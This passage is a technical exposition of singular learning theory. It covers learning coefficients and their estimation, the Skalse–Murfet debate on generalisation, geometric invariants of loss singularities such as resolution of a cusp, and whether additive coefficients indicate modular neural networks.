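Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They took copies of each model saved at different points in training and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over selected stretches of training, the number of values needed per weight increased linearly with the estimated λ, and a linear fit explained at least 98% of the variance.

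Other ways of damaging the models gave less consistent results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, models with higher learning coefficient estimates mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Models with higher estimates also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear for noise of a fixed size, and the curves for removing attention heads were too jagged for the researchers to extract a threshold.

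The close fit for quantisation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities rise during training, so plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. The estimator also measures how much the loss rises, on average, at sampled weights near the trained ones. Rounding moves the weights too, so we should expect some agreement whatever the geometry. The absolute values also don't fit the formula. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights, which at a tolerance of 0.5 would imply a tiny fraction of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values and sensitivity to the estimator's settings as problems with current estimates. The experiments support comparing estimates from different points in one model's training, but not reading them as a count of bits.

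### Skalse's criticism

A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images even though it could also have fitted random labels. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) criticises the explanation that the posterior favours regions with low λ, that these regions contain simple functions, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse rejects the conclusion that a low λ means a simple function, which might seem to follow if a low λ means a short description.

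The argument in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* has three premises:

- To understand how a learner generalises, one has to understand its inductive bias, meaning which of the functions that fit the data it prefers.
- For a Bayesian learner with parameters, the prior and the parameter-function map determine the inductive bias.
- Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

Skalse concludes that the theory cannot explain generalisation. The first two premises of the argument are hard to dispute for Bayesian learners. The third is false if taken literally, because λ depends on the parameter-function map. For example, when the true slope is 0, y = wx has λ = 1/2 and y = w²x has λ = 1/4. But the premise is right about the general theorems, which hold for any analytic map that meets their conditions, so they can't by themselves show that neural networks assign low coefficients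 to simple functions.

Skalse illustrates the gap with a model that has 15 parameters and represents polynomials of degree up to four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

When the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, the functions f(x) = 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. The constant function is intuitively the simplest, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more directions in parameter space around it leave the function unchanged. Skalse concludes that the learner will prefer a complicated function to a simple one.

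The learning coefficients do not differ in this model. With one data point at x = 1, the excess loss is (f(1) − 1)², and f(1) always changes at rate 1 as θ₁ changes. The loss is therefore u² in suitable coordinates at every solution, so λ = 1/2. If the inputs instead vary enough to determine the whole polynomial, each of the polynomial's five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, just as the product ab does in the two-weight network. This gives λ = 5/2 for every polynomial. The functions x⁴ and 1 differ only in their highest multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The higher multiplicity gives functions very close to x⁴ more prior volume than functions very close to 1, so the model has the kind of bias Skalse describes, but this bias does not affect λ.

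A different model, with a single weight, supports the general claim:

f(x) = (1 − w)x⁴ + w + w²(w − 1).

At x = 1 the output is 1 + w²(w − 1), so only w = 0 and w = 1 fit the data point. The model computes x⁴ at w = 0 and the constant 1 at w = 1. The excess loss is w⁴(w − 1)², so λ is 1/4 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant. With repeated noisy observations at x = 1, the posterior odds in favour of x⁴ grow like n^(1/4). If w(w − 1)² replaces w²(w − 1), the posterior favours the constant instead, although the two solutions still compute the same functions. Whether the intuitively simpler solution has the lower λ therefore depends on the parameterisation.

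### Murfet's reply

Replying in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet said he wasn't sure which solution of an earlier version of the polynomial example had the lower coefficient, but granted that one could build a model in which the simpler function had the higher one. In his view, such a model would not contradict the theory, because λ measures the complexity of representing a distribution with a particular model's parameters and is "not some intrinsic model-free complexity of the distribution itself".

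He contrasted λ with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something on a universal computer. Kolmogorov complexity measures how many bits it takes to specify a program from scratch, whereas λ measures how many more it takes to refine a parameter that is already almost right. A learning machine could require many bits for this refinement even near a simple function.

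Skalse answered that the example was meant to show this, and the two found no technical claim on which they disagreed. Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all. He thought the theory came close to answering this, subject to doubts about its large-data limit and about the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Skalse did not find the question very mysterious. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Both agreed that the theory had not answered this, and Murfet accepted that some popular expositions could give readers the impression that it had. Skalse later added a note to the post saying that Murfet had "clarified my point very well".

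The theory narrows the second question. In Bayesian learning, when the model can represent the truth, the expected generalisation error falls like λ/n, so part of the question becomes why neural networks have low coefficients on natural data. Skalse accepted that this step was relevant and non-trivial, and thought it likely that low λ is associated with simple functions in neural networks. But Skalse argued that once one assumes this association, λ is no longer needed. On this view, simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's parameter space, and gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data.

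Both explanations rely on parameter volume, but Skalse's depends on how much volume each function occupies at the precision training reaches, while the learning coefficient gives only the rate at which volume shrinks as precision increases. The comparison of x² with 10⁸x⁴ shows that the amount and the rate can rank solutions in opposite orders.

### Ranking solutions and noticing changes

λ depends on the parameterisation, so comparisons are safest between solutions with the same architecture and data. If their losses are also equal, λ can still rank them. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, which control the steps of gradient descent. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on test images. The true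 coefficients of these networks are unknown, so the researchers interpreted only the relative values of the estimates.

Ranking solutions by their learning coefficients does not show what makes one less complex than another, since idle weights, duplicate units, error correction and a value shared between inputs can all make the loss flatter.

The coefficient can also show that something changed during training. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, a 2024 study by Carroll, Jesse Hoogland and others, examined how transformers learn to use earlier parts of their input to predict later ones. According to Carroll's summary, this ability emerges in distinct stages, which the researchers could detect by probing the local geometry of the loss.

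With the data and architecture fixed, a change in the exact λ means that the germ has changed, but the same change in λ can have several causes. A rise from 1/2 to 1 could mean that a weight that had no effect on the loss now has one, turning x² into x² + y². It could also mean that two weights that already affected the loss now affect it more strongly, turning x⁴ + y⁴ into x² + y². A change from x² to x⁴ + y⁴ would go undetected because λ would stay at 1/2. Measuring the coefficient for one component or one kind of data at a time can narrow down where a change happened, but finding out what the network has learned still requires examining its behaviour or internal computation.

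## Geometric information beyond the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ is a single number, while the germ of the loss has infinitely many Taylor coefficients. Murfet and Troiani describe this information in layers, where the rth layer contains the coefficients of order up to r. Geometers have several summaries of a germ that retain more information than λ. The functions x², x²y² and x⁴ + y⁴ all have λ = 1/2 at the origin, so they are a good test of what each summary adds.

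### Hessian rank

The rank r of the Hessian is the number of independent directions in which K rises quadratically, and it stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates. The rank is 1 for x² and 0 for both x²y² and x⁴ + y⁴.

The rank also puts limits on λ. By the splitting lemma, suitable coordinates turn K into a sum of r squares plus a remainder in the other d − r coordinates. Since K is never negative, the remainder is never negative either, so its lowest-order terms have order four or more. The near-optimal region is largest if the remainder is zero and smallest, up to a constant factor, if the remainder is a sum of fourth powers. Hence

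r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

For a model with 100 weights and a Hessian of rank 40, λ lies between 20 and 35.

If the zero set is smooth and K rises quadratically away from it, λ equals r/2, and d and r determine the germ completely. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this happens in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For addition modulo p, the networks have 2p inputs and p outputs, so each hidden unit has 3p weights. One rescaling of those weights leaves the function unchanged, so each unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, or 10 when p = 7, until the network has enough units to represent every function of its type. The paper presents this formula as a reference value for generic solutions, not a classification of all solutions. At these generic solutions, the invariants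 below give no information beyond the rank. They matter at special solutions, such as those where some units are idle.

### Multiplicity

The multiplicity m is one more than the power of the logarithm in the volume law. It equals 2 for x²y² and 1 for x⁴ + y⁴, so rank and multiplicity together distinguish all three test functions.

Suppose a model predicts y = w₁w₂…w_L x and the true slope is 0, so K = w₁²w₂²…w_L². Every solution has λ = 1/2, but m equals the number of weights that are zero. The effect of m on volume can be large. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, K is below one millionth on 0.1% of the interval for one weight and on 84% of the cube for ten, although λ is 1/2 at the centre of both.

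m is hard to measure from data because it enters the free energy through log log n, which rises only from 2.2 at ten thousand examples to 3.0 at a billion. Over any range of sample sizes an experimenter could cover, log log n looks almost constant.

### The Newton polyhedron

For a model with two weights, each monomial xⁱyʲ with a nonzero coefficient in the Taylor series of K gives a point (i, j). The Newton polygon is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of each one. With more weights, it is called the Newton polyhedron. Its distance l is the value of s at which the diagonal point (s, s, …, s) first enters it. Murfet and Troiani define the polyhedron of a Turing machine in this way and show that λ ≤ 1/l.

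The polygon of x² is the region i ≥ 2, that of x²y² is a quadrant with its corner at (2, 2), and that of x⁴ + y⁴ lies above the segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The diagonal enters all three at (2, 2), which gives 1/l = 1/2. It enters the quadrant at a corner and the other two partway along an edge, which is why x²y² has a higher multiplicity. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) includes the general rule for ideals generated by monomials, which comes from earlier work. Applied to the loss, the rule gives λ and m exactly whenever K is comparable to a sum of squared monomials, as it is when every output of a network is a single product of weights.

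In other cases, 1/l is larger than λ. If y = (a + b)x and the true slope is 0, then K = a² + 2ab + b², so l = 1 and the bound is 1. But λ is 1/2, because K is the square of the single coordinate a + b. The polygon shows that each weight affects the output, but not that both affect it in the same way. Using a + b as a coordinate makes the bound exact, so the polygon, unlike λ, depends on the choice of coordinates.

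In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) test whether the polygon of a two-weight model is reliable. They factor the terms of K on each edge and check that no factor repeats more than l times. The last example fails this test because the factor a + b appears twice and l = 1. When the test fails, they replace b with b + ca^p, for suitable c and p, and try again. Earlier versions of this procedure, which goes back to Varchenko in 1976, could run forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps, which gives what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables.

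Two further examples will be useful. Take a model with weights x and y that multiplies its input by y² − x³, and suppose the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant,

K = (y² − x³)² = y⁴ − 2x³y² + x⁶.

The zero set of K = (y² − x³)² is a cusp, a curve with a sharp point at the origin. The exponents of the three monomials in K lie on one line, which the diagonal meets at (12/5, 12/5). The factor y² − x³ has multiplicity 2, which is less than 12/5, so λ = 5/12. For K = (y² − x⁵)², the diagonal meets the corresponding line at (20/7, 20/7), so λ = 7/20.

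### Tangent cones

*Hypothesis testing near singularities and boundaries* (2018) informally describes the tangent cone of a set at a point as all the tangent vectors obtained by approaching the point along paths in the set. The algebraic version keeps only the lowest-degree terms of the equation that defines the set. The two can differ slightly. For the cusp y² = x³, the lowest-degree term is y², which gives the whole line y = 0. But x cannot be negative on the cusp, so paths reach the origin from only one side, and the geometric cone is the half of that line where x ≥ 0.

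Neither the tangent cone nor λ determines the other. The curves y² = x³ and y² = x⁵ have the same tangent cone at the origin by either definition, but the corresponding losses have λ = 5/12 and 7/20. The functions x² and x²y² have the same λ, but the tangent cone of the zero set is one line for x² and two crossing lines for x²y².

| Excess loss | Hessian rank | λ | m | Algebraic tangent cone of the zero set |
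|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | one line |
| x²y² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | two crossing lines |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | a single point |
| (y² − x³)² | 0 | 5/12 | 1 | one line |
| (y² − x⁵)² | 0 | 7/20 | 1 | one line |

The cone also gives information that the Hessian lacks. At the origin, the Hessian of a²b² is zero in every direction, whereas the cone contains only the two axes. In the model y = abx, this means either weight can move away from zero without changing the output, but not both together.

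Tangent cones in function space help describe the likelihood ratio statistic, which compares how well a restricted model and a larger one fit the same data. *Likelihood ratio tests and singularities* (Drton) shows that, under regularity conditions, the statistic's large-sample distribution is that of the squared distance from a random Gaussian point to the tangent cone of the restricted set, after a linear transformation. For example, suppose we test whether a 2×2 linear map has determinant zero, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and independent noise of equal variance across outputs. If the true map has rank 1, the cone is a flat three-dimensional space and the statistic has mean 1. If the true map is zero, the cone is the whole set of matrices with determinant zero, which is typically closer to a random Gaussian point, and the mean is 2 − π/2, or about 0.43. The singular point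 at zero therefore has a precise effect on the statistic, but the cone describes the set of functions the model can represent, not the zero set of the loss.

### Resolving the cusp

A resolution of singularities gives the same value for the cusp as the Newton polygon did, λ = 5/12, and shows where it comes from. *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities* (Fadinger-Held and Windisch, 2026) contains the calculation for the function that defines the curve. Squaring that function halves the exponent from 5/6 to 5/12.

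The aim is to find coordinates in which K is a product of powers, because volumes are then easy to calculate. Suppose that K is close to u^(2k) in some coordinate u, and that the change of variables multiplies small areas by |u|^h. The condition K < ε means |u| < ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating |u|^h over that interval gives a multiple of

ε^((h+1)/(2k)).

If several such factors occur, the one with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly and dominates the volume, so λ = min (h+1)/(2k).

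The basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a point with a curve that has one point for each direction through it. For the origin of the plane, put y = xv, so that v is the slope of the line from the origin to (x, y). Then

y² − x³ = x²(v² − x),

and areas change by a factor |x|. The line x = 0 in the new coordinates is an exceptional curve, meaning that all of it corresponds to the old origin. On it, y² − x³ vanishes to order k = 2 and the area factor to order h = 1. (A second set of coordinates, x = uy, covers the vertical direction, where nothing new happens.) The other factor, v² − x, describes a parabola. The cusp has become smooth, but the parabola is tangent to the exceptional curve, so no choice of coordinates near the point of contact makes K a product of powers.

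Blowing up that point of contact, with x = sv, gives

y² − x³ = s²v³(v − s),

with area factor |s|v². Three lines now meet at one point: the two exceptional curves s = 0 and v = 0, and the original curve v = s. A third blow-up, with v = st, separates them:

y² − x³ = s⁶t³(t − 1),

with area factor s⁴t². The third exceptional curve is s = 0. It crosses the second at t = 0 and the original curve at t = 1, and it crosses the first in the other set of coordinates. At most two curves meet at any point, and none are tangent, so K is now locally a product of powers everywhere.

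| Curve | k, order of y² − x³ | h + 1 | (h + 1)/(2k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exceptional curve | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Second exceptional curve | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Third exceptional curve | 6 | 5 | 5/12 |
| Original curve | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The minimum is 5/12. As a check, (y² − x³)² is at most of order ε when |x| < ε^(1/6) and |y| < ε^(1/4), and these bounds define a box with area proportional to ε^(5/12).

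Hironaka proved in 1964 that every analytic function has a resolution of this kind. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states a version in which each hypersurface has its own pair (k, h). The multiplicity m at a solution is then the largest number of hypersurfaces that attain the minimum and meet at a single point above that solution. For the cusp, only the third exceptional curve attains the minimum of 5/12, so m = 1.

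A calculation that covers only part of the neighbourhood still gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient, because the only error it can make is to leave out volume. For example, examining only the vertical direction after the first blow-up gives 1/2, which is an upper bound on the true value of 5/12. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* uses the same reasoning, restricting the calculation to an open set where a convenient change of coordinates is invertible.

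The list of pairs (k, h) is not an invariant, because one can always add unnecessary blow-ups. For example, K = x² needs no resolution, but blowing up the origin adds an exceptional curve with ratio 1 and leaves the minimum ratio at 1/2.

### The remaining poles

To extract more than the minimum in a way that does not depend on the chosen resolution, one can use the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

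where φ is the prior density. The integral converges when z is positive and extends to the whole complex plane, apart from poles at negative rational numbers. The pole closest to zero is at −λ and has order m. The other poles give the rest of the volume law. Each term ε^μ in V(ε) produces a pole at −μ, and logarithmic factors raise its order.

For the cusp, the area of the region with K < ε and x ≤ 1 can be worked out directly as

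V(ε) ≈ 7.96 ε^(5/12) − 4 ε^(1/2).

The exponent 5/12 comes from the sharp point and 1/2 from the two arms of the curve, where the local learning coefficient is 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the second term reduces the area by 23%, and the exponent measured at that tolerance would be 0.39 instead of 0.417. In the free energy, the correction shrinks like n^(−1/12), which falls to a tenth only at a trillion examples.

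The later poles can also distinguish functions with the same λ and m. If the prior density varies near the origin, the exponents for x² are generally 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on, while x⁴ + y⁴ also has the exponents 1 and 2. But the full list of exponents does not determine the germ. The functions x⁴ + y⁴ + cx²y² with positive c all have the same exponents, although different values of c usually give inequivalent germs.

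### Jets and simple singularities

Geometers can also compute the log canonical threshold, the learning coefficient's complex counterpart, from the dimensions of sets of jets. A jet of order j is a path x(t), y(t) with all terms beyond t^j discarded. If x(t) starts at t² and y(t) at t³, then y² and x³ both start at t⁶, so the path satisfies y² = x³ up to order 5 whatever its remaining coefficients are. A jet of order 5 has seven such coefficients, so these jets form a set of dimension 7. In *Singularities of Pairs via Jet Schemes*, Mustaţă proved that the threshold equals the number of variables minus the largest ratio, over all j, of the dimension of the set of order-j solutions to j + 1. For y² − x³ this gives 2 − 7/6 = 5/6, and so 5/12 for its square. More generally, as *The dimension of jet schemes of singular varieties* (2014) explains, the threshold governs how fast these dimensions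 grow with j.

Jets also describe how many ways there are to leave a solution while staying close to the zero set. They are of limited use for neural networks because the formula concerns complex solutions. The complex threshold of a single function never exceeds 1, whereas the real learning coefficient of a sum of d squares is d/2.

Vladimir Arnold's classification of simple singularities lists the germs near which only finitely many types occur up to smooth changes of coordinates. Most of the functions on his list take negative values near the critical point, so they cannot be excess losses. The minima that remain all have the form

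u₁² + … + u_{d−1}² + v^(2j),

with λ = (d − 1)/2 + 1/(2j). For these, λ and the number of weights determine the germ completely. But an isolated minimum with two or more degenerate directions belongs to a continuous family, as x⁴ + y⁴ + cx²y² does. A finite dictionary from germs to algorithms is therefore impossible in general unless it treats many inequivalent germs as the same.

### Which invariants have a computational meaning

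The clearest case is the Taylor coefficients of a Turing machine's germ, which Murfet and Troiani express through counts of errors that make the program's output wrong. An entry's influence function, in their terms, consists of the counts for single errors in that entry of the code. The rank of the Hessian is the number of linearly independent influence functions, so it is full exactly when no entry's influence function is a linear combination of the others. Similarly, in a neural network that fits its data exactly, the rank is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the outputs.

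The shape of the Newton polyhedron depends on which Taylor coefficients are nonzero, so it reflects some of this meaning. If error correction removes every term below order q, the polyhedron moves away from the origin and λ is at most d/q.

The other invariants have suggestive examples but no comparable theorem. Multiplicity counts the zero weights in a chain, and the tangent cone of y = abx shows which weights can change independently. But a linear network can also have multiplicity 2 because of the rank of the map it learns, so multiplicity does not identify a chain. On the third exceptional curve of the cusp, x shrinks like t² while y shrinks like t³. These relative rates explain the extra volume near the sharp point, but they do not obviously describe any step the model performs. The later poles are even further from having a computational interpretation.

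Newton polyhedra, like Taylor coefficients, depend on how the coordinates are labelled, while multiplicity, the poles and the resolution's minimum do not. Hessian rank does not depend on the labels either, but it still has a computational meaning. Murfet and Troiani's general analysis of the germ covers the first two layers, and they say that the higher ones need more algebraic geometry. Their hypothesis that the geometry encodes a program's internal workings depends heavily on those higher layers, because typical programs are highly degenerate and the Hessian misses much of their structure.

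### What can be computed for real networks

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied their exact algorithm to small networks that reuse the same 2×2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each hidden value to a fixed power. Two parameters determine the whole matrix. At the origin every network outputs zero. They compared the exact λ with estimates from the sampling method of Lau and colleagues. The results when the activation squares its input were:

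| Layers | Exact λ | Sampling estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates are too low, but they correctly fall as depth increases. In two-layer networks, however, changing the activation from a cube to a fourth power lowers the exact λ from 0.188 to 0.150 but raises the estimate from 0.081 to 0.093. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one fixed set of sampling settings, and such estimates are sensitive to these settings, so better tuning might reduce the errors. The exact method handles only two parameters and took more than an hour on some of the larger networks.

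Shirodkar writes that a full resolution is guaranteed to exist but is "not practically computable" for networks of ordinary size. *Dead Directions* proposes measuring how the loss behaves along a straight line through a solution. If K grows like t^(2k) at distance t from the solution, Shirodkar calls k the Kullback–Leibler order of that direction, and calls the direction dead if the Fisher information along it falls to zero at the solution. For finite k above 1, and under conditions on the model, the Fisher information falls like t^(2(k−1)), so the slope α of its log-log plot against t gives k = 1 + α/2.

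In the model y = w²x with true slope 0, the derivative of the output with respect to w is 2wx, so the Fisher information is proportional to w². Its log-log slope against w is therefore 2, which gives k = 2 and the correct λ = 1/(2k) = 1/4. A larger example is a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Moving both sets of weights by t changes the output by order t², so k is again 2. With a third layer whose relevant weights also start at zero, k is 3. In a test on a deep linear model with k = 2, Shirodkar measured a slope of 1.96 ± 0.07 and recovered λ = 0.253 ± 0.004, against a true value of 0.25.

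These tests used known solutions and directions, with t set by hand. Neither is known in a trained network, and Shirodkar describes how the method can fail there. In practice researchers compute the Fisher information from the gradients of the loss, which all shrink as the network fits its data, so every direction can appear dead. The measurement can also produce a clean straight line with the wrong slope, so a good fit does not confirm the result. The abstract's claim that λ, m and a further statistical quantity can be read from a single saved copy of a network therefore seems optimistic.

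An exact measurement of K along one line can miss how K behaves off that line. For example, the zero set of K = u²a² + u⁶ is the smooth line u = 0. Along the u-axis, K equals u⁶, so the learning coefficient of this slice at the origin is 1/6. K rises quadratically away from every other point of the zero set, and the full calculation at the origin gives λ = 1/2 with m = 2. Shirodkar proves that a two-parameter family with exactly these values satisfies all the conditions of the theorem, which guarantees only the coefficient of the slice.

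For the cusp, the result depends on the choice of lines. K grows like x⁶ along the x-axis and like a fourth power along every other line through the origin. Adding the contributions from the two axes gives 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, the correct learning coefficient, but any other pair of perpendicular lines gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Shirodkar's theorem does not apply because it requires a smooth zero set, and this one is not smooth at the origin. An investigator would need to know the shape of the singularity already to choose the right pair.

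## Independent modules and the additivity of learning coefficients

A network is easier to understand if it consists of modules, groups of parameters that each do their part of the computation independently of the others. An exact theorem connects modules to loss geometry by showing that when the excess loss is a sum of terms that share no weights, its learning coefficient is the sum of the terms' learning coefficients. Some researchers have used this to argue that Bayesian learning favours modular networks, and that the geometry can help find the modules.

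### The additivity theorem

Suppose a network's weights fall into two groups, x and y, and the excess loss near a solution is

K(x, y) = K₁(x) + K₂(y),

where both terms are zero at the solution. Let K₁ have learning coefficient λ₁ and multiplicity m₁, and let K₂ have λ₂ and m₂. Then K has

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

The proof uses the integral that appears in the free energy, taken over a small box around the solution. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the integral factorises:

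∫∫ exp(−n[K₁(x) + K₂(y)]) dx dy = ∫ exp(−nK₁(x)) dx · ∫ exp(−nK₂(y)) dy.

For large n, the two factors are proportional to n^(−λ₁)(log n)^(m₁−1) and n^(−λ₂)(log n)^(m₂−1). Their product is proportional to

n^(−(λ₁+λ₂)) (log n)^(m₁+m₂−2).

The power of n gives λ, and the power of the logarithm, m − 1, gives m. A smooth positive prior density changes only the constant in front. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) proves a more general version for collections of functions.

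For example, suppose two separate chains, y₁ = abx₁ and y₂ = cdx₂, both have true slope 0. With suitably scaled inputs, K = a²b² + c²d². Each chain has λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin, so the pair has λ = 1 and m = 3.

If K is instead a product K₁(x)K₂(y), the zeta function, rather than the exponential integral, factorises, and its pole nearest zero comes from the factor with the smaller coefficient. Lin shows that λ is therefore the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, and that the multiplicities add if λ₁ = λ₂. For instance, x²y⁴ has λ = 1/4, the value for y⁴ alone, while x²y² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

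This is because a sum is small only when both terms are small, so it describes two parts of a network that must both be right. A product can be small when just one factor is, so it describes two parts of which at least one must be right.

### When a network's loss splits

If two modules share no weights and produce different outputs, as the two chains do, the loss splits exactly. It also splits if the modules handle different inputs. If a fraction p of the inputs goes to one module and the rest to the other, then K = pK₁ + (1 − p)K₂, and the positive constants do not affect λ. Murfet and Troiani found that the Hessian splits into blocks in a similar case, that of Turing machines with separate branches.

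Often, however, modules add their contributions to the same output. Suppose that the network outputs f₁ + f₂, where f₁ depends only on x and f₂ only on y, and that the network fits the correct output exactly at the solution. Let e₁ and e₂ be the changes in the two contributions when the weights move away from the solution. The excess loss under squared error is the average of (e₁ + e₂)² over the inputs, which is

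K = K₁ + K₂ + 2E[e₁e₂],

where K₁ and K₂ are the averages of e₁² and e₂². The last term involves both groups of weights, so the theorem does not apply directly.

Additivity survives if the two errors are not too strongly correlated. Suppose there is a constant ρ below 1 such that, everywhere near the solution,

|E[e₁e₂]| ≤ ρ√(K₁K₂).

Since 2√(K₁K₂) is never larger than K₁ + K₂, the cross term is at most ρ(K₁ + K₂) in size. Hence

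(1 − ρ)(K₁ + K₂) ≤ K ≤ (1 + ρ)(K₁ + K₂).

K is therefore comparable to K₁ + K₂, and comparable functions have the same λ and m. The inequality always holds with ρ = 1 by Cauchy–Schwarz, so the condition excludes only errors that can cancel completely or come arbitrarily close to it.

That exclusion matters in practice. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two modules, ax + b and cx² + d, with x taking at least three values. Each module alone has two well-determined weights and λ = 1, so additivity would give λ = 2. But raising b and lowering d by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so only three directions affect the loss and λ = 3/2. Additivity fails in the same way for any two modules that can both shift the output by a constant. Treating b + d as a separate third part restores additivity in this example.

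Strong correlation also matters at realistic sample sizes, even when ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.9, K can be as small as a tenth of K₁ + K₂ in some directions. If λ = 5, the volume of nearly optimal parameters could then be up to about 10⁵ times what it would be if K equaled K₁ + K₂. This lowers the free energy by at most about 11.5, which does not grow with n and so does not affect λ. But with a thousand examples, λ log n is only about 35, so the reduction could be about a third as large as that term.

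### Additive coefficients without modules

If modules make the coefficients add, we might find modules by looking for groups of weights whose coefficients add. To test two groups, x and y, we can measure the coefficient for x with y fixed at the solution, do the same for y with x fixed, and compare the sum with the coefficient for the whole network.

| Excess loss | λ for x alone | λ for y alone | Sum | Actual λ |
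|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + xy + y² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (x + y)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x²y² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The learning coefficient λ of the loss x² + xy + y² is additive even though the two weights interact. This loss arises when a model multiplies two input features by x and y and adds the results, if the features have unit variance and correlation 1/2. The best value of x depends on y, but the Hessian is invertible, so λ is half the number of weights.

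Learning coefficients also add at every minimum with an invertible Hessian. Each group of weights contributes half its size, so the total is d/2 however the d weights are divided. A dense network with no modules would therefore pass the additivity test at such a minimum for every division. Although modularity implies additivity under the stated conditions, additivity is not evidence of modularity.

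A failure of additivity is more informative, because it shows that the two groups interact. The interaction can lower or raise λ relative to the sum. In (x + y)², which corresponds to perfectly correlated features, changing either weight alone from zero raises the loss, but changing both by opposite amounts does not. In x²y², changing either weight alone from zero leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it.

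When the correlation is just short of 1, this distinction is hard to measure at finite precision. With a correlation of 0.999, the exact λ is 1, but moving along the direction x = −y raises K by only a thousandth of the squared distance moved. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, this increase barely restricts the region K < ε until ε falls below about 0.002. A measurement at a coarser tolerance would give a value near 1/2, as if the features were identical.

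### The argument that modular networks are more degenerate

Bushnaq and colleagues use additivity in a heuristic argument for modularity. They start with free directions, which are changes to the weights that keep the behavioural loss at zero and so preserve the network's outputs on the training data. Two free directions do not interact if moving along one leaves the other free. For a loss of w₁² in a space of three weights, w₂ and w₃ can both take any values, so the network has two degrees of freedom. For a loss of w₁²w₂² in a space of two weights, there are also two free directions at the origin, but moving along either one removes the other. This network has 2λ = 1 effective parameter out of two, so it has only one degree of freedom.

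Suppose a network has two modules with separate inputs and outputs, and all the weights that would connect them are zero. If those weights stay at zero, the loss splits into one part for each module, and the numbers of free directions in the two modules add up. If the modules were connected, free directions in one might interfere with free directions in the other, and the total could be lower. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, a more modular network has a lower learning coefficient, and that networks are therefore biased towards modularity.

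The function x²y² illustrates the loss of freedom that the argument relies on, but in (x + y)² the interaction creates a free direction that neither part has separately. The argument covers only the free directions that interaction may destroy, not those it may create, so it does not determine which effect is larger in a typical network.

Holding the connecting weights at zero also omits their contribution to the learning coefficient. Consider a linear model y = Wx with two inputs and two outputs, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the true map copies each input to its own output, the solution has two modules with one weight each, and their coefficients add up to 1. But the two connecting weights also have to be zero for the output to be correct, and this adds another 1, so the full coefficient is 2. It is also 2 if the true map mixes the inputs, so a modular solution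 has no advantage here. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs divided into two equal modules, half of the 10,000 weights are connecting weights.

Reusing a component can also lower λ by more than separating components does. In the gated model that contains both a shared value and a lookup table, the lookup solution is more modular, because each table entry handles one label independently of the others. But its λ is 5, compared with 1 for the shared-value solution.

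Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that their argument does not rule out non-modular networks with lower coefficients, that they have not characterised the free directions that involve connecting weights, and that real networks may have no modular solutions with low loss. They also allow that non-modular solutions might be much more numerous, but say they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage of their own. Reuse looks like one such reason, at least when different parts of a task have the same answer.

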